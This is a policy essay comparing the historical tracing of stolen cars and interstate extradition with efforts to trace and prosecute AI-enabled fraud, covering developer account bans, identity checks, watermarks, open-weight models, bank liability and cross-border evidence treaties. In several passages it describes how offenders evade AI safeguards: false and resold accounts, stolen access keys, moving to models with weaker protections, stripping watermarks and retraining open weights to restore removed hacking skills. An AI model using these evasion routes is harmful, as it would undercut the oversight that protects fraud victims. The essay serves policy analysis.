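In 1967 the FBI opened the National Crime Information Center, a computer system that included a national file of stolen vehicles. It made it possible for an officer to have a plate checked while the car was still in front of him. The system came 55 years after the insurers' first national list and did not replace it. In 1987 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, still described two national databases, the FBI's and the insurers'. Police use of the FBI's system was voluntary.

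Carmakers numbered their vehicles in different ways until federal rules required a standard 17-character vehicle identification number from the 1981 model year. Its ninth character is a check digit, which makes a crude alteration easy to spot. To calculate it, a computer converts any letters to numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight for its position, adds the results and divides by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with X standing for 10.

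In an imaginary number made of seventeen 1s, the weighted total is 89, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. This matches the ninth character, so the number is valid. If a thief changes the final 1 to a 7, the total rises by 12, because the last position has a weight of 2. The new total of 101 leaves a remainder of 2, which no longer matches. The check catches any single digit changed to another, but not a complete number copied from a wreck.

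The number also gave no protection once thieves had cut up the car. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motor Vehicle Theft Prevention Statutes* explains that doors, bonnets and wings carried no identification, so police could rarely prove that a loose one came from a stolen car. "Chop shops" dismantled cars and sold the parts for repairs, much as the Californian ranch had done in the 1930s. In 1984 Congress authorised rules requiring manufacturers to mark the main parts of the most frequently stolen models, and made it a federal crime to alter or remove an identification number. In 1992 it extended the marking to more models and made running a chop shop a federal crime.

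A 1999 evaluation for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, estimated that professional thieves stole between 33 and 158 fewer cars for every 100,000 with marked parts. The range was so wide that, after more than a decade, it was still unclear how much the marking had achieved.

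## Tracing the use of AI

Licence plates were useful to police for five reasons. Every car on the road had to carry one, a state issued it, no other car in that state had the same number, and any officer could read it from the pavement. The plate also identified a particular car, which a thief could not easily copy even if he swapped the plate.

No record of AI use has all five features. Private companies own the nearest equivalents and largely decide what to record and who may see it. But a fraudster who uses AI still has to contact the victim and collect her money, and those steps also leave records.

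| Record | Is it compulsory? | Who issues it | Who can read it | How offenders get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with an AI developer | For most use of hosted models | The developer | The developer, and police who make a legal request | False names, stolen access keys, resellers |
| Identity check on a customer | Only if the company asks | A government issues the document | The company that checks it | Forged or borrowed documents |
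| Mark on AI-made content | In the EU | The developer | Anyone with the right detector | Removing the mark, or using a model that adds none |
| Telephone number | For any ordinary call | A telephone company | The person who receives the call | False caller ID, SIM cards bought in bulk |
| Bank account number | For any bank transfer | A bank | The payer and both banks | Other people's accounts |
| Cryptocurrency address | For any cryptocurrency payment | Nobody, since the user's software creates it | Anyone | A new address for each victim |

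### Accounts with AI developers

The developer of a hosted model such as Claude, ChatGPT or Google's Gemini can store a user's email address, payment details, IP addresses and often conversations. This is more than police could get from a licence plate, which identified a car but left no record of where it had been.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, says that software picks out suspicious accounts and employees then decide whether the user has broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. Google uses software to screen requests to Gemini, builds limits into the model and disables the accounts of people it catches.

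The usual penalty is a ban. Anthropic closed 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second, according to No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects companies' figures. Users appealed against about 52,000 of the second-half bans and won 1,700 appeals, or roughly one for every 850 accounts closed. The true rate of mistakes could be higher, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and many people may not appeal. The number of bans is also a poor count of criminals, since Anthropic closes accounts for any serious breach of its rules, including use from a country where it does not offer Claude.

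A banned user can open another account. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes how operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 false accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. In another case, a hacker took a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records would have pointed to the victim, much as a swapped plate pointed police to the wrong owner.

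When a reseller passes on its customers' requests, the AI provider's account records don't identify those customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 false accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. If one of them had been planning a fraud, Anthropic's records would have led only to a false account.

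Monitoring also requires a developer to work out from a user's words what he intends, whereas an officer with a list of stolen cars only had to compare plate numbers. The Chinese dating-app studio gave Claude instructions that looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation showed that the customers were paying and believed they were talking to people. The studio also used one company's model for conversations, another's to suggest replies to its paid human workers, and a third's to edit pictures. OpenAI has also seen others use different models at different stages, so each developer may see only part of the crime. Anthropic often catches accounts like the studio's through the reseller networks they belong to, rather than through what their users write.

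### When developers tell the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) says about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They closed the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then found that the killer had opened a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, DW reported.

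OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so employees can report a user who has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have reported the first account. It made more than 200 reports to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). But it gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so outsiders cannot tell whether it reports most of the dangerous users it finds or very few.

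These criteria concern violence. Anthropic shares what it learns about hackers and fraudsters with the authorities "where appropriate". US law does not generally require a developer to report a fraud, but it requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, about 300 times the rate of its reports to police. Software can recognise many abusive images, while a threat or a fraud usually takes human judgement, so a similar duty for fraud would not produce similar numbers. But it would remove a company's choice about whether to report a scammer it had already identified.

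Police can also ask a developer about a user. Government requests to OpenAI rose from 309 in the second half of 2025 to 794 in the first half of 2026. In the earlier period, OpenAI handed over data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details and 62 of 75 requests for the content of conversations, but only 1 of 10 emergency requests.

Even 794 is tiny compared with the roughly half a million complaints the FBI receives in six months. One reason is probably that detectives do not know whom to ask, because a victim usually cannot tell which AI, if any, wrote the messages she received.

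### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks would tie an account to a person, as a certificate of title tied a car to its owner. By April 2026, Anthropic had begun to introduce them for "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The company can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document if they want to build software on some of its most advanced models. Each document can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days.

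That limit makes large networks of accounts more expensive, since someone who wanted 5,000 accounts at once would need about 5,000 documents. It would do little to stop a small gang, which needs only a few. Criminals can buy or borrow real documents, and AI helps them make false ones. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned banks that fraudsters were using AI-made pictures and documents to pass such checks. The companies also cannot easily measure whether the checks work, because a user who refuses one may be a criminal or may simply not want to show a passport to use a chatbot.

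Offenders can move to a company with weaker checks. Anthropic watched employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu try to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best-protected public model, and then give up. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Car thieves similarly took stolen cars to states without title laws. If US law required the same check of every developer, offenders would lose the American alternatives but could still use foreign ones.

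Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could check their customers too. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who rented enough computing power to train a large AI model that could be used for hacking. The rule had not taken effect by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the orders behind it. Under such a rule, companies would record who rented a computer but not what the customer did with it.

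### Marks on AI-made content

Detectives first need to learn that an AI was involved, and a mark on the message could show this. Developers use two main methods. One attaches a signed record to a file, stating which program made it and when. Altering the record breaks the signature, but a screenshot leaves the record out, and many websites remove it when a user uploads the file. The other method hides a pattern in the content, such as tiny changes to the pixels of an image.

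In text, the pattern has to lie in the choice of words. Researchers at the University of Maryland published a method in 2023 in which the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. In ordinary writing, about 50 per cent of the words would be favoured ones. If 140 of the 200 words in a letter are favoured, the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in ten million, so someone who has the key can be almost certain that the letter carries the pattern.

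A short message is much harder to identify. Having 14 favoured words out of 20 is the same proportion, but a person would reach it by chance about one time in 17. Scammers send a lot of short messages. They can also ask another AI model to reword a long one, which breaks up the pattern.

Some people worried that marking would make AI writing worse. In 2024, Google published results from a test of its text mark on nearly 20 million Gemini replies, in which users rated marked and unmarked replies about equally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts again rejected the complaint when Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text.

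Detectors for unmarked AI content have a poor record. OpenAI released one for text in January 2023 that caught only 26 per cent of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, and withdrew it within six months. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested detectors on fakes that people had shared online in 2024 and found that open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than in older laboratory tests.

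A company can more reliably detect images made by its own AI. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its detection tool recognised about 98 per cent of pictures made by its DALL-E 3 generator and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of pictures not made by AI. It caught only 5 to 10 per cent of pictures from other companies' generators. Even the low rate of false alarms would matter in police work. If an officer checked 10,000 pictures, of which 100 came from DALL-E 3 and the rest were genuine, the tool would catch about 98 but could also flag up to about 50 genuine ones, so up to about a third of the flagged pictures would be genuine.

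Hidden patterns are also vulnerable to deliberate removal. UnMarker, a tool that University of Waterloo researchers published in 2025, cut the detection rate for the toughest image watermark they tested to 43 per cent.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The second deadline passed only days ago, so there is no evidence yet of how well companies are complying.

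Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission completed in June. National authorities enforce the duty, and Ropes & Gray warns that they may interpret it differently. ComplianceHub.wiki reports that signatories must make their detectors work with one another's marks by 2 February 2027. Until then, an officer with a suspicious video may have to try each company's detector in turn. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that most people cannot access the detectors, so someone who receives a marked image still learns nothing from the mark.

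Marks in AI-generated content will probably do more against fake news pictures than against fraud. A victim who hears a cloned voice on the phone would have to record the call and run a detector before sending the money. A mark also shows only that AI made something, which is now true of many honest emails and advertisements. To find who made it, police would still need the AI developer to match the content to an account.

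### Models that nobody monitors

People can run an open-weight model without using the developer's servers. The developer then has no account to close, no conversations to review and no opportunity to ask for identification. The EU's duty to mark AI output also covers open-source systems, but a user who can edit the software can usually remove the part that adds the mark.

The largest open-weight models need more memory than a home computer has, so many offenders would have to rent machines or use a company that runs the model for its customers. Police could ask the rental or hosting company for its records. A hacker using a stolen cloud account, or a gang that could afford its own hardware, would leave no such trail.

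Publishers have tried to limit misuse by changing the model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. But the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

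The likely explanation is that hacking depends largely on general programming and reasoning skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. This fits with Anthropic's finding that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the answers contain little about those subjects.

Moonshot made the model's files public on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can now train it further on the missing material. The better locks that carmakers fitted in the 1920s also made crime harder without making criminals easier to trace. But a thief had to defeat the lock on each car, whereas one person who restores Kimi's missing skills can share the altered model with everyone else.

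### Numbers a fraud still needs

Whatever AI model a fraudster uses, he has to contact someone and collect the money. Telephone numbers seem most like licence plates, since a company issues each one and the person called can see it. But callers can use cheap software to display a false number. American telephone companies now attach a digital signature to calls on modern networks. The signature includes one of three grades of confidence that the caller is entitled to the number shown. A call from abroad usually gets the lowest grade, which confirms only where the call entered the network, and older equipment cannot carry the signature.

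Criminals can also get real phone numbers in bulk. In October 2025 police in Latvia seized about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards, which a gang had rented out to people who wanted to open online accounts under other people's numbers. Europol, the EU's police agency, linked the service to more than 49 million accounts. Many websites use a phone number to check that a new user is a real person, so unreliable phone records had made the account records that depended on them unreliable too.

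Bank accounts are the strongest of these records. American banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, while AI developers have no comparable general duty. To avoid being identified, fraudsters use the accounts of people they have paid, recruited or deceived. Since 2020, British banks have compared the name a payer types in with the name on the receiving account, much as a title clerk compared a car's two numbers. Banks in the euro area have had to do the same since October 2025. The check fails when the scammer can plausibly explain the name, for example by saying that the account belongs to his company's finance director.

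Every cryptocurrency payment appears on a public ledger, so anyone can see the addresses involved, but an address does not identify its owner. When the money reaches an exchange that has checked its customer's identity, police can ask the exchange for the customer's name. Scammers prefer exchanges in countries that do not require such checks. The issuers of some dollar-linked coins, including Tether, can freeze coins at any address, which gives police a substitute for a bank freeze if they trace the money before the scammer swaps it for something else.

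### Who pays when a scam succeeds

Insurers built the first national list of stolen cars because they covered the owners' losses. Nobody in the United States who holds the records of an online fraud has as strong a reason to use them. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a bank generally has to refund a consumer if a thief takes money from her account without permission, but not if the thief deceives her into sending it. The Iowa woman sent the money herself, so she bears the loss.

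Telephone companies earn money by carrying calls, and social media companies by selling advertising, including dishonest advertising. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta, the owner of Facebook, projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. It banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Even a far smaller share of revenue would give Meta a financial reason to tolerate suspect advertisers, whereas car insurers had no such reason to tolerate thieves.

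AI developers earn little from any one scammer, and bad publicity hurts them somewhat. But they do not have to pay the victim unless she wins a lawsuit, so they monitor for scams mainly out of conscience and concern for their reputation.

Britain has moved most of the loss from bank transfer scams to banks. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to repay people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim and usually within five working days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

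The equal split is the best-designed part of the rule because it gives the receiving bank a reason to look for suspicious accounts, just as 1920s insurers had a reason to look for altered engine numbers. The victim's bank already had an unhappy customer to deal with, but the receiving bank used to lose nothing by holding a fraudster's account. It now pays half the cost of every fraud that passes through one.

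British banks returned about £112 million in the rule's first nine months, 88 per cent of the money it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Under the earlier voluntary scheme, they had returned 62 per cent of all losses of this kind in 2023. The two figures cover different sets of payments, but the increase is too large for this difference to explain fully.

The effect on fraud itself is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20 per cent fewer such cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule applied for less than three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases fell by 8 per cent from a year earlier, while losses rose by 12 per cent. Banks may be stopping more small frauds and missing larger ones. The fall in cases is some evidence against critics' fear that customers would become careless once they knew they would get their money back.

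Much cross-border fraud falls outside the British rule. If the Iowa woman had lived in Leeds and transferred her savings, worth roughly £75,000, to a British account that the scammer controlled, she would probably have got nearly all of the money back. If she had moved it to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, bought coins and sent them to the fake trading platform, she would have had no claim, because the rule excludes transfers to one's own account and payments in cryptocurrency. It also excludes payments abroad, so scammers have a strong incentive to steer victims towards these routes.

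British banks also complain that they pay for crimes that begin elsewhere. UK Finance traced about 70 per cent of the 2024 cases to online sources, mostly social media. Banks have lobbied for technology companies to share the cost, much as car insurers lobbied for the Dyer Act. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed that platforms would have to compensate banks that had repaid victims if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and did not remove it. That rule gives platforms a reason to act on warnings, but not to look for unreported scams.

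Since December 2024, Singapore has held telephone companies as well as banks responsible for losses from scams in which a link tricks someone into giving up their account details. The bank pays if it neglected its duties, such as sending alerts about payments. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to block fraudulent text messages, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the whole loss. The rules do not protect people who approve a payment themselves.

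## Reaching an offender in another jurisdiction

Good records may give police a suspect's name and address, but he may live where they have no power to arrest him. American states had this problem with one another from the beginning. In the 1930s they developed several ways around it, but countries have fewer ways to reach suspects in one another's territory.

### How one state got a fugitive back from another

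The Constitution requires a state to hand over anyone who is charged with a crime in another state and has fled from justice. Under a 1793 federal law, the governor seeking the fugitive sends a formal demand with a certified copy of the charge. The other governor has the fugitive arrested and held until an officer comes to collect him.

In 1930, if Missouri wanted a kidnapper whom police had found in Chicago, its governor had to approve the extradition papers and send an officer to Illinois with them. The governor of Illinois could hold a hearing, and the kidnapper could ask a court to release him. According to *Crime Control and Uniformity of Criminal Laws* (Crihfield and Wendell, 1952), Missouri had to establish that the kidnapper was properly charged, was the man named in the charge, had been in Missouri at the time of the crime, and had since fled. A witness who left the state was even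 harder to bring back, because extradition applied only to people accused of a crime.

The governor could also refuse. In 1859 a Kentucky grand jury charged Willis Lago, a free Black man who lived in Ohio, with helping a slave to escape. Governor William Dennison of Ohio would not surrender him because helping a slave to escape was not a crime in Ohio. Kentucky sued. In March 1861, with southern states already leaving the Union, the Supreme Court held in *Kentucky v. Dennison* that Dennison had a moral duty to hand Lago over, but that no federal court could enforce it.

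Governors kept this freedom to refuse extradition for another 126 years and used it sparingly. *Interstate Extradition* (Lowens, 2026) found newspaper reports of 229 refusals between 1930 and 1987, or about four a year. Newspapers must have missed some, but Crihfield and Wendell also describe co-operation as overwhelmingly the norm. Many of the refusals look justified today. Governors typically protected people who seemed to be innocent, who faced wildly excessive sentences, or who were Black and had escaped from chain gangs or lynch mobs in the South.

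Governors lost the freedom to refuse extradition in *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987). In January 1981, Ronald Calder drove into a couple outside a grocery store in Puerto Rico, apparently after a quarrel, and killed the woman. Two sworn statements accused him of reversing over her. He was charged with murder, released on bail, and went home to Iowa, whose governor refused to return him unless Puerto Rico brought "a more realistic charge". The U.S. Supreme Court overruled the 1861 decision because federal courts could already order state officials to obey other parts of the Constitution, and it saw no reason to treat extradition differently.

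### The Fugitive Felon Act

In 1933 Harry Toy, the chief prosecutor in Detroit, suggested making it a federal crime to cross a state line to escape prosecution. Federal officers could then arrest the fugitive anywhere and take him back without involving a governor, because the whole country was one jurisdiction for federal crimes. Under federal procedure, a federal judge only had to confirm the fugitive's identity and check that there were grounds for the charge.

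Congress adopted the idea in May 1934 in what is now usually called the Fugitive Felon Act, which covered fleeing witnesses as well as suspects. Toy cared most about the witnesses. He and Shepherd wrote in *The Problem of Fugitive Felons and Witnesses* (1934) that, in their own experience, murderers had escaped punishment by persuading the only witness to leave the state.

The government could try the fugitive only in the federal district where he had committed the original crime. This made little sense as a way to punish flight, but it ensured that he would end up in the state that wanted him, where state officers could arrest him for the murder or robbery. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, who introduced the bill, doubted that using a federal charge to get around extradition was constitutional, but courts later upheld the Act.

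In practice, the FBI mostly used the Fugitive Felon Act to find fugitives. Agents arrested a fugitive on the federal charge and handed him over to police in the state where they caught him. The state that wanted him then had to extradite him in the ordinary way. *The Fugitive Felon Act*, a 1960s law review note, counts 8,676 arrests but only 27 federal prosecutions between 1956 and 1962. From 1961, the FBI would not begin a search unless the prosecutor in the state that wanted the fugitive promised to bring him back for trial.

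Federal officers sometimes delivered the fugitive to the state themselves. The Justice Department's 1983 legal opinion *Authority for the Removal of Fugitive Felons* quotes a 1951 internal memorandum saying that if extradition failed, the government could still take a fugitive back under the federal charge and hand him to the state. An escaped Georgia prisoner who faced this after his arrest in Massachusetts argued in 1950 that the federal route deprived Black fugitives of the chance to ask a sympathetic governor for refuge. The court told him to raise the matter in Georgia. The refusals Lowens found suggest that he had lost a real chance of refuge.

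The *Fugitive Felon Act* note argues that arresting a fugitive without returning him gave the states much less than Congress had intended. But a state could not extradite anyone until somebody had found him, and few local forces could search in other states. The Justice Department's policy is much the same today. Its *Protection Of Government Processes* says prosecutors should seek a federal charge only if the state is determined to get the fugitive back and try him.

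### Agreements between the states

States could also help one another directly, though the Constitution requires Congress to consent to any compact between them. Before 1934 Congress had approved only eight compacts about crime, all concerning rivers and lakes on state borders. *The Interstate Compact* (Dean, 1934) describes the kind of problem they addressed, such as a gambling boat on the Mississippi escaping one state's law by crossing the middle of the main channel. In 1909 Mississippi and Arkansas agreed that each could enforce its laws across the whole river.

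In June 1934 Congress consented in advance to any compact between states for preventing crime or enforcing criminal law. Dean, a Justice Department lawyer, suggested ten uses for such compacts, from joint crime laboratories to simpler ways of returning fugitives. He also thought police gave up too easily at the border. In most states a private citizen could arrest someone for a felony, so an officer who crossed the line could too. But in about thirty states the officer lost his protection if no felony had in fact taken place. He also could not take his prisoner home without the governor's permission.

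The states made little use of the compacts. A compact is a contract, so every state has to accept identical wording, whereas a model law can take effect as each legislature passes it. State officials formed the Interstate Commission on Crime at Trenton, New Jersey, in October 1935. According to Miller's *Crime Control as an Interstate Problem* (1937), the commission soon had four proposals ready, and several states had adopted at least one within a year. Crihfield and Wendell list the states that had not joined by early 1952, which gives these totals for the 48 states of the time.

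| Measure | What it allowed | States |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform law on fresh pursuit | Officers from another state could follow a suspected felon across the border and arrest him | 37 |
| Uniform law on extradition | Standard papers, a simple way for the fugitive to agree to go back, and the surrender of people who had never been in the state that wanted them | 39 |
| Uniform law on witnesses | A judge could order a witness to testify in another state | 43 |
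| Compact on parole and probation | One state supervised another's released offenders, who could be taken back without extradition | 48 |

The pursuit law addressed the complaint that St. Louis had taken to Congress in 1932, but it did not apply across the bridge in Illinois. Twenty years later, Illinois had adopted none of the three uniform laws, and Missouri still lacked those on extradition and witnesses. Both states may have had other rules that served some of the same purposes, and the federal kidnapping law had dealt with the crime that worried St. Louis most. Attorney General Mitchell had feared roughly this outcome, in which states would do less once Washington did more.

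Even where the law applied, it covered only the chase. The officer had to take the prisoner to a local magistrate, who held him for extradition. Much of the delay at this stage disappeared because fugitives could agree to go back, and Crihfield and Wendell say they very often did. According to Lowens, every state except South Carolina and Mississippi now has the uniform extradition law.

### Someone who never crossed the line

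The uniform extradition law's most important change was to let a governor surrender a person who did something in one state that amounted to a crime in another, even if that person had never left home. Under the earlier law, a man in an 1894 case had stood in North Carolina and shot and killed someone across the border in Tennessee. Tennessee could not extradite him because he had never been there and so could not have fled.

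Online fraud is more like that shooting than like a car theft. If a man in Ohio uses AI to cheat a woman in Iowa without ever going there, the Constitution does not oblige Ohio to hand him over, though its governor may do so under the uniform law. The same gap is central to a recent dispute over Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor whom Louisiana wants to prosecute for sending abortion pills into the state. Lowens points out that federal extradition law does not apply to her because she was not in Louisiana at the time.

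The gap barely matters for fraud, because federal prosecutors can charge the man in Ohio with wire fraud and have him taken to Iowa without either governor's approval.

### Why states usually co-operated

States could rely on one another partly because they shared a constitution and much of the same legal tradition. An Ohio governor might dislike Georgia's prisons, but he understood a Georgia indictment, and robbery was a crime in both states. The FBI could also search for a fugitive in every state, whether or not the local sheriff supported the case.

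Until 1987 nobody could force a governor to extradite a fugitive, so legal compulsion cannot explain why refusals were rare. Lowens argues that governors complied because they wanted their own demands honoured. No state went to federal court over a refusal before 1987, apparently because winning would have taken away its own governor's right to refuse. Fugitives fled both into and out of every state, so each had a reason to cooperate.

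No common constitution compels countries to cooperate either, so reciprocity is the part of the American arrangement that could most easily work between them. But it depends on each side wanting something from the other. Cambodia has scam compounds with victims in America, while few American gangs cheat Cambodians, so Cambodia has less to gain from a reciprocal arrangement.

Extradition between countries normally depends on a treaty, and the United States has none with Cambodia, China or Russia. Most treaties also require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, a rule that Governor Dennison wanted between US states but the Supreme Court rejected. Fraud and hacking are crimes almost everywhere, so this rule seldom protects a scammer, but it could protect someone charged under an AI-specific law that the other country lacks. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens.

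The FBI has no international equivalent. Interpol links the police forces of nearly every country and circulates requests to find wanted people, a role similar to that of the FBI's bulletin of wanted fugitives, but its staff cannot arrest anyone.

### Getting evidence from another country

Police usually need evidence from abroad before they have anyone to extradite. Suppose a woman in Munich loses her savings to a fraudster, and German detectives have reason to think he wrote his messages with a model hosted in California. Under mutual legal assistance, the treaty procedure for obtaining evidence abroad, a German prosecutor drafts a request and sends it through the German authorities to the Justice Department in Washington. Lawyers there check whether the request meets American standards. A request for the content of the conversations must establish probable cause, meaning specific grounds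 for believing that they contain evidence of a crime. An American prosecutor then asks a judge for a warrant, the company produces the records, and they go back to Germany by the same route.

A panel appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The Council of Europe found in 2014 that six months to two years was normal among the countries it surveyed. Both figures are old, but the procedure still has as many steps. The delay matters more for a chat log than for a stolen car, because the log may no longer exist by the time the request is answered. OpenAI, for example, normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it.

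Police can therefore ask for a copy to be preserved first. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to be able to order this quickly and to keep a contact point open at all hours. It also requires them to make hacking and computer fraud crimes, so it partly does for countries what the uniform laws did for the states. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025), Rwanda became the 78th country to join, in January 2025, shortly after Brazil and Nigeria. The United States has been a member since 2007, but China, Russia and Cambodia are not members. Even with the evidence preserved, the detectives in Munich would still have to wait for the rest of the procedure before receiving it.

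The United States and the European Union have each tried to cut out the other government.

| Route | Who can use it | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Countries with a treaty, and sometimes others as a courtesy | About 10 months on average for requests to the United States in 2013 |
| European Investigation Order | Most EU countries, with one another | Up to 120 days |
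| Agreement under the US CLOUD Act | Britain and Australia, with the United States | No common deadline, but the order goes straight to the company |
| EU production order | EU countries, to companies that offer services in the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

The CLOUD Act of 2018 came out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for them, but Microsoft argued that a warrant did not cover data in Ireland. While the Supreme Court was considering the question, Congress settled it by requiring companies subject to American law to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored.

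The Act also lets the government make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies in serious cases. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. In the first two years, British authorities sent American companies about 20,000 orders, nearly all of them for live interception, while American authorities sent 63 to British companies. The imbalance reflects where the companies are, and it suggests that countries whose citizens use American AI models have more to gain from such an agreement than the United States does.

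Since 18 August 2026, the EU's rules have let a prosecutor in Munich send a production order to a company's representative in the EU, even if the data are in California. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The rules cover email, messaging and cloud storage. They apply to other online services only if storing users' data is a defining part of what they offer, so lawyers could disagree about whether a chatbot is covered. American law generally forbids companies to give the contents of messages to a foreign government that has no CLOUD Act agreement, so an American developer could break the law at home by obeying the German order. The EU's rules are less than four months old, so it is too early to say how often this will happen.

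Even a ten-day answer is slow for tracing a bank transfer, which the FBI prefers to pursue within 72 hours, but it is fast enough to identify the account of someone who spends weeks winning a victim's trust. No rule on data requests helps against a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

### The UN convention

The United Nations adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after a campaign that Russia started, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It would give countries outside the Budapest Convention similar duties to preserve evidence and help one another. Just Security reports that the new treaty draws on the Budapest Convention and is compatible with it, and that 32 of the countries that signed in Hanoi already belonged to the older treaty.

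The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members. Only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States has not signed. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to come into force. Some governments and many human-rights groups also object to how widely the UN convention would let police share evidence.

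Governments are already arguing over a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate one. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe proposals from China and Russia that explicitly cover AI. China wants countries to punish the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. It also suggests making companies liable if they provide advertising, technical support or payment services to criminals when they should have known they were doing so. Russia's much longer list includes the criminal use of AI, and ends with a clause covering other harmful acts committed through computer networks. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and want evidence of a gap before any new crimes are added.

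The case for restraint is strong on fraud and hacking, because the convention defines its crimes without reference to particular technologies and so covers a break-in by an AI agent as well as one by a person. China's idea about suppliers is more interesting, since scam compounds depend on payment firms and advertisers, but a country can impose such a duty on its own companies without a treaty.

A new treaty also cannot make governments willing to use it. The UN convention on organised crime already provides for extradition and the exchange of evidence in cases involving organised groups. The United States, Cambodia, China and Russia have all been parties to it for about twenty years, but scam compounds still grew up in Cambodia.

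### From Cork to Tennessee

Extradition works, though slowly, when the other country is willing. Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian, joined the Conti ransomware group in September 2021. He wrote malicious software and held data stolen from 12 victims, eight of them American. By the FBI's estimate, Conti attacked more than 1,000 organisations and had collected at least $150 million in ransoms by January 2022. It disbanded later that year.

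In July 2023, at the request of the United States, Irish police arrested him in Cork, where he was living under a temporary protection scheme. CyberScoop's *Conti ransomware crew member sentenced to four years in prison* (2026) reports that he was asleep within reach of an open laptop running Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that hackers often misuse. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Ireland in Connection with Conti Ransomware* (2025), he had continued committing cybercrime until days before the arrest.

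An Irish court kept him in custody during the extradition case, and he arrived in Tennessee in October 2025, 27 months after his arrest. He faced charges there because Conti had extorted about $634,000 in bitcoin from two victims in the state, in one case disrupting a sheriff's department, a police force and ambulance services. He pleaded guilty in June 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and in September a judge sentenced him to four years.

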